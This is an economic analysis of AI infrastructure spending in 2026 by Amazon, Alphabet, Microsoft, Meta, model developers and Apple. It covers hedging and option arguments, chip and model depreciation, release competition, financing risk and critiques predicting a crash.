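Demand has grown quickly too. Most of the third-quarter results below come from Liu (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital expenditure.

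| Third quarter of 2026 | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Cloud revenue ($ billion) | Cloud growth in a year | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 46.0 | 39% | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 30.7 | 103% | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 33.2 | 48% | 18.6 |
| Meta | 34.9 | – | – | −2.1 |

Microsoft's business customers had also signed contracts for $677 billion of future services, 73 per cent more than a year earlier. But the four companies' combined free cash flow over twelve months fell from $209 billion to $62 billion.

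Investors reacted differently to these results. Microsoft's shares rose by about 4 per cent, while Amazon's fell by about 7 per cent. Alphabet's fell by 12.6 per cent on 29 October, the worst day in the company's history, reducing its value by about $500 billion. Its cloud revenue had doubled, but Chittum reports that investors were worried about its search business, where growth had slowed from 19 per cent in the first quarter to 12 per cent in the third.

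### What each company has to insure

Alphabet has the clearest case for a hedge, as its bad day in October illustrates. Search revenue would have been about $4 billion higher in the third quarter if it had still been growing at 19 per cent. Cloud revenue was almost $16 billion higher than a year before, and Alphabet kept about 36 per cent of it as operating profit. If people are starting to ask chatbots instead of searching, the cloud business is earning more as the search business weakens.

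This hedge may pay off even if a competitor's chatbot takes searches from Alphabet, because the competitor needs computers to run it and may rent them from Alphabet. If demand for AI collapses instead, Alphabet will lose money on its data centres but its search business will be safer. However, one slow quarter is weak evidence that AI is hurting search. Some of the cloud growth also came from selling chip systems to other companies, and those sales may not continue at the same pace.

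Amazon has less to fear from chatbots, but it could lose cloud customers. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of its ordinary storage, computing and networking. If so, a customer who can't get AI capacity from Amazon may take the rest of its business elsewhere too. Under the newsvendor rule, that lost business would be part of the cost of a shortage.

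Signed contracts are a better justification for Microsoft's AI spending than insurance against losing office software sales to AI agents. Building for customers who have already signed is less risky, provided that they can pay. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that about 45 per cent of its contracted orders came from OpenAI, which was losing money. OpenAI's orders depend on the success of AI as much as the data centres do, so they don't diversify Microsoft's risk.

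Meta's case for spending on AI as insurance is weaker. Its revenue grew by 26 per cent in the third quarter, and it earns money from AI mostly by making its advertising more effective. Its sales so far show no sign that people are leaving Facebook and Instagram for another company's AI assistant, though they might one day. Meta also has less outside demand for its computers than the cloud companies, which can rent theirs to whichever AI companies succeed.

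A model developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI has no older business to protect, so buying more computing power increases its risk instead of hedging it. The purchase may still be an excellent investment.

The case for insurance also depends on how hard it is to catch up. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among many companies' models. The paper, first posted in January and revised with new data in December, is the source of the earlier finding that AI companies may invest too little because improved models also win users from free alternatives.

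By their estimate, a developer that stopped releasing new models while its rivals continued would lose about 87 per cent of its market share within a year. But the developer with the highest weekly revenue changed eleven times in 116 weeks, although Anthropic held first place in 106 of them. Falling behind is therefore expensive, but a developer can recover by releasing a better model if it can still get the computing power to train one. Large companies with long contracts probably switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, which makes a lead last longer but also gives a developer that has fallen behind more time to catch up.

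### What can still be stopped

On a call with investors in October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that if Meta had built too early, it would use the extra computers for its existing business and, in the worst case, slow construction until demand caught up. This plan is closer to the option argument than his earlier remark about misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars. However, the option to slow construction applies only to future data centres, so it would not recover money already spent.

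The cost of buying capacity before it is needed depends on what the company has bought. Alphabet said that servers and networking equipment made up about 65 per cent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, and data centres the other 35 per cent. If a company spent $100 billion in those proportions and had no use for any of it for two years, the equipment would lose $32.5 billion of its value and the data centres $3.5 billion, assuming that the equipment stays useful for four years and the data centres for twenty.

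The company would therefore keep more flexibility by securing the land, building and power first and ordering the chips later. Suppose a data centre costs $35 billion before chips and $65 billion for the chips, and the finished centre will be worth either $130 billion or $50 billion, with even odds. Ordering everything at once loses $10 billion on average. If the company waits to see demand before ordering the chips, and can sell an unused building for $15 billion, it gains $30 billion or loses $20 billion, for an average gain of $5 billion.

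An empty building with a power connection can therefore be a good growth option, particularly if power takes longer to get than chips. But Alphabet is spending most of its money on chips, so it has already exercised much of its option. Shortages also push companies to order early. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its capital expenditure for 2026. It had also agreed to $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun.

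Those promises cover several years and include energy and parts for systems that Alphabet will sell to others. Alphabet may be able to delay or renegotiate some of them. But a company that can stop building and still has to keep buying is less able to limit its losses than a drug company that can end a research agreement. BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of its annual report, warns that temporary shortages may increase overinvestment, because companies sign long contracts to secure future capacity and are then exposed if demand disappoints.

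#### Leases with a way out

Companies can keep some flexibility by renting. BIS describes a growing practice in which outside investors build data centres and lease them to technology companies on long contracts with exit clauses. Meta, for example, owns 20 per cent of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

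Under the Louisiana agreement, announced in October 2025, Meta's first lease lasts only four years and Meta can choose whether to renew it, which resembles a real option on the building. Meta also guaranteed the other owners part of the building's value for the first 16 years, so leaving early could require a large payment. An outsider who sees only the four-year lease will underestimate what leaving could cost Meta.

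An exit clause without such a guarantee protects the tenant by moving the loss to the landlord and its lenders, but the idle building costs the economy just as much. BIS adds that companies disclose few of the terms of these deals, and that a borrower might pledge the same asset to more than one lender. The construction contractors are financially weaker than the technology companies, so they could fail if the technology companies exercised their option to slow down.

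### What the companies learn

A company that runs large AI systems learns how to keep thousands of chips working together, get more output from each one and train the next model with fewer failed attempts. Meta told investors that its Muse models are expensive to run now, but that it expects to make them more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That improvement would be very hard to achieve without running the models.

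Alphabet is the best example of a skill that has lasted. It began using its own AI chips, called TPUs, in 2015, and sales of TPU systems to other companies contributed to its cloud growth in the third quarter of 2026. The early chips must have lost most of their value long ago, but Alphabet could use what it learned from each design in the next one, which a company that had only bought Nvidia chips could not have done.

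Zhang and Zhang measured how quickly a lead fades, using 47 releases that clearly improved a developer's position relative to the leading developers. The gain averaged 0.51 standard deviations of capability across models at first, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. The margin of error is wide, but a developer seems to lose about half of such a gain within a year. The fall resembles Lockheed's 39 per cent annual loss of experience, except that here the gain shrinks because rivals catch up, even if the developer forgets nothing.

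A lead can still be valuable while it lasts. The extra revenue that came with these releases did not measurably decline within a year, though this estimate is also imprecise. Knowledge of how to run models cheaply probably spreads faster. Zhang and Zhang estimate that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71 per cent a year between early 2024 and October 2026, mostly because new models offered more for the money. A company that halves its costs may therefore keep the advantage for only a few months.

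As with research, a company probably learns much more from its first large system than from its tenth, and it might learn the same things by renting. When spending reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, most of it has to earn its return by serving customers.

### How long a chip has to last

Companies disagree about how long their equipment will stay useful. Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of a server over six years in their accounts, and Meta spreads it over five and a half. In 2025 Amazon shortened the period to five years for some of its equipment because AI was developing quickly. Wachter and Wachter assume four years.

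Suppose chips costing $100 million earn $40 million in their first year, after running costs. The table shows the net present value at a 10 per cent discount rate, depending on how long the chips stay in use and whether newer chips reduce their earnings.

| Years in use | Earnings stay at $40 million | Earnings fall by 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −$31 million | −$37 million |
| 3 | −$1 million | −$18 million |
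| 4 | $27 million | −$4 million |
| 6 | $74 million | $14 million |

In the second column, the same purchase is sound if the chips last six years, but it is a private overinvestment if the company should have expected them to last four. Two competent managers who agree about first-year demand could therefore disagree about whether to buy.

The company's early profits won't settle the argument, because they depend on how many years it spreads the cost over. If it uses six years, it will report a first-year profit of about $23 million, but if it uses three, it will report less than $7 million on the same business. Alphabet spent roughly $33 billion on servers and networking equipment in the third quarter. Spread over six years, that is $5.6 billion a year, and over three years it is $11 billion a year.

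An old chip can still be worth running after a better one goes on sale. On Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, the rent on a rack of chips could fall by 97 per cent before the owner would save money by switching it off. But if the owner can't get more electricity, replacing the rack early may be worthwhile, because a newer one could earn much more revenue from the same power.

#### Models age faster than chips

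Zhang and Zhang measured the life of the models rather than the chips and found it far shorter. The typical leading model on OpenRouter lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its initial growth, and they estimate the loss over a year at about 96 per cent. Newer models from rival developers took roughly four fifths of the lost share, while the developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third. Cutting the prices of older models had almost no effect.

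A model that loses 96 per cent of its market share loses less of its revenue if the market is growing fast. Paid sales on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical model's first year, so models still on sale at the end of that year had lost only about 8 per cent of their revenue. Zhang and Zhang think the rest of the market grew more slowly. If sales had grown at the rate of OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the typical model would have lost between 67 and 78 per cent of its revenue.

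By one estimate, if a developer keeps 60 per cent of revenue after the cost of running a model, the model's sales must reach an annual rate of 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost within a month of release. A model that cost $500 million to develop would need an annual sales rate of about $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion. Few models could reach that level if developers started from nothing each time, but developers reuse data, methods and partly trained models.

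A new model can usually run in the same data centre as the one it replaces, so a model's short life is not a reason to write off the chips. It does mean that the developer must keep paying for new models to keep the chips in use serving its own customers.

#### Releases as a preemption game

Zhang and Zhang also model the timing of releases by two developers. Each developer would rather jump ahead of its rival, or fall behind and save money, than stay level. In the resulting preemption game, the developers take turns leading and never release a new AI model in the same month.

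If a release costs 0.6 per cent of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four models a year. A cartel that maximised their joint profit would release three, so the two rivals together overinvest. But a planner who also counted the benefit to customers would release between six and twelve, depending on how much those customers value better models, so competition can still produce fewer releases than would be best for society.

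This complicates the BIS estimate that AI companies invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, though the two studies are about different things. Zhang and Zhang's game covers the release of models that developers could improve anyway, and it leaves out debt and bankruptcy, so it doesn't show whether the companies are building too many data centres. It also has no stable solution of the kind they looked for when a release costs between 1 and 3 per cent of annual revenue.

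### The profits that would justify the spending

Wachter and Wachter instead assume that the companies are not destroying value, then calculate how much more productive AI must have become for that to be true. They include Oracle as a fifth company.

In 2022 the five spent $155 billion. If that was just enough to replace old equipment, and equipment lasts four years, they owned about $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they are on course to spend $2,452 billion, including an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027. Suppose they wanted to expand their stock of equipment to m times its original size, and had to replace a quarter of it every year. Their total spending over the four years would be

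620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m].

The three terms are first-year replacement of old equipment, expansion, and replacement over the following three years. For them to total 2,452, m must be about 2.7. In the model, companies want 2.7 times as much equipment only if the AI business has become 2.7 times as productive.

Investors in this model require a return of 15 per cent a year, on top of the 25 per cent needed to replace old equipment, so every $100 of equipment has to earn $40 a year. The expanded stock of about $1.67 trillion has to earn roughly $670 billion a year, compared with about $250 billion before the boom.

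AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud together had revenue of $110 billion in the third quarter, or $440 billion at an annual rate. That was about 56 per cent more than a year earlier, and another year of the same growth would take the annual rate past $670 billion. Part of this revenue has nothing to do with AI, however, and the companies must pay for staff, electricity and other costs out of it. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out whatever AI adds to advertising and retail sales. The companies are not yet earning the required profits, which are large but not absurd.

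Wachter and Wachter's calculation assumes that the investment is sound, so it can't be evidence that it is. They acknowledge this and give two reasons the assumption may be wrong. Managers may be too optimistic, or they may be counting on market shares that add up to more than the whole market. Even if each company expected to be the only survivor, the required increase in productivity would be high. Among the four largest companies, it would range from 2.0 times for Amazon to 3.6 times for Microsoft.

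In their model, spending can fall even if the original investment was worthwhile. If AI makes no further leap after 2027, the companies will have the equipment they want and will need only to replace it. Annual spending would settle at about $441 billion, less than half the 2027 figure. That drop could still bankrupt a chipmaker or builder that had expanded to meet the 2027 demand.

#### When cash runs short

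BIS is more concerned with financing. It reports that investment has outrun the companies' earnings and free cash flow, and that some are borrowing to cover the difference. According to Liu, the rating agency S&P expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and not to recover until about 2029.

Negative cash flow is normal for a company that is expanding quickly, because it pays for a data centre up front and collects the revenue over many years. Jassy told investors that spreading the opportunity over 25 years would be more convenient, but that Amazon could fund its plan, which is probably true. But borrowing makes it more expensive to overestimate how long chips will stay useful, because a company may still be repaying the loan after the chips have stopped earning much.

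### Must the boom fail?

In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (December 2025), the economist Servaas Storm argued that the boom must end in a crash. He gave four reasons: revenue would never justify the planned $5 trillion of investment, companies would borrow heavily to buy chips that might be obsolete in two or three years, suppliers could not build the data centres fast enough, and larger models were no longer improving much.

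Storm's last argument, that language models only match patterns, has held up worst. Storm cited Apple research in which models failed to solve a well-known puzzle even when given the method. On Zhang and Zhang's measure, however, the capability of the best available model kept rising by about one standard deviation a year until at least October 2026. Storm also listed programming among the specialised uses that would pay off without enormous data centres. But general-purpose models do the programming on OpenRouter, where it accounts for about half of the use that Zhang and Zhang could classify.

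Later results have weakened part of Storm's first reason, which was that customers were unlikely to pay enough for such modest services and that the cost of running models was growing faster than sales. Microsoft's cloud growth has since accelerated, with demand still exceeding supply, and Google Cloud has earned a healthy margin. Storm may still be right that total revenue will not repay the investment, because repayment is a much higher standard than rapid growth.

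It is still unclear whether his second reason holds. The companies have borrowed more, as he predicted, and nobody has owned the latest chips long enough to know how long they will earn more than they cost to run. If they last only three years and newer chips keep reducing their earnings, the investment in the earlier payback example loses money. BIS is also worried about the debt but does not conclude that a crash is inevitable.

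The third reason was partly right. Microsoft has had to wait for capacity, and BIS reports shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment. But these shortages are hard to reconcile with Storm's expectation of an oversupply of AI services. If companies can't build data centres quickly, those that already own them can charge higher rents for longer. Both could happen in turn, as in shipping, where a shortage encourages too many orders and a glut arrives when suppliers finally deliver them. The boom could plausibly fail this way, but this doesn't prove that it must.

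### How much computing can Anthropic afford?

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why his company did not buy as much computing capacity as its most optimistic forecasts would justify. Its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, but it has to order capacity a year or two before it knows what its revenue will be. He said that if Anthropic bought enough for a trillion dollars of revenue, it would inevitably go bankrupt even if it took in $800 billion.

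Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue thinks demand will reach either $100 billion or $50 billion next year, and that computing costs 60 cents for every dollar of revenue it can support. Ignoring other costs, the developer's profit would be as follows.

| $ billion | Demand is 100 | Demand is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders computing for 100 | 40 | −10 |
| Orders computing for 50 | 20 | 20 |

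If a loss had no further consequences, the larger order would be better on average whenever the chance of high demand was above 60 per cent. If the $10 billion shortfall would bankrupt the developer and destroy a further $100 billion of value, the chance would have to be above 87 per cent. A developer could therefore be fairly confident of tenfold growth and still be right to order for only half of it.

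Alphabet could make the same mistake and pay the $10 billion from its other businesses. A rich company therefore has good reason to build more than a developer with the same forecast, even if both are equally willing to take risks. The developer can also rent the data centre from the richer company, paying more in exchange for a shorter commitment.

Amodei's reasoning assumes that investors would refuse to cover a shortfall, which may be too pessimistic while they are enthusiastic about AI. It also leaves out customers lost permanently to competitors. Anthropic's caution is also relative. Wachter and Wachter report that it has committed to five gigawatts of capacity using Amazon's chips, with the growth beginning in 2027. At Amodei's estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion a gigawatt, that is worth $50 billion to $75 billion.

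### Apple holds back

Apple is the main example of a large technology company that chose not to join the build-out. In the year to September 2025, its capital expenditure was about $12.7 billion, less than a tenth of Amazon's in 2025. It spent about $90 billion buying back its own shares in the same year, so it could have afforded to build more. In January 2026 it announced that its next generation of models, including those behind a new version of its assistant Siri, would be based on Google's Gemini models.

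Apple's capital expenditure was about 3 per cent of its revenue that year, while Meta's was 54 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. This gap is evidence that the companies are not simply copying one another. What each company has to lose explains spending at Apple and Alphabet better than at Meta, whose advertising business is still growing quickly.

Apple had less reason to hurry because it makes most of its money from devices. Customers who want a better AI assistant can install one on their iPhone, which is easier than replacing the phone. As long as several developers compete to supply models, Apple can choose among them and let others bear the losses from early mistakes. This fits well with Salant's argument that an established company may do better to buy from the inventor.

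Holding back has had drawbacks. In March 2025 Apple postponed the improved Siri it had advertised the year before, which suggests that it lacked some of the skill needed to build it. A company with little experience of its own may also find it harder to judge a supplier's model or switch to another.

By holding back, Apple is betting that good models will stay easy to buy. If only one or two suppliers survive, they can raise the price, and Google, a possible supplier, also makes a competing phone system. The greater danger is that people will stop needing a phone to use AI, or will care more about the assistant than the device it runs on. Apple would then need the models to protect its main business, after its rivals had spent years learning to build them.
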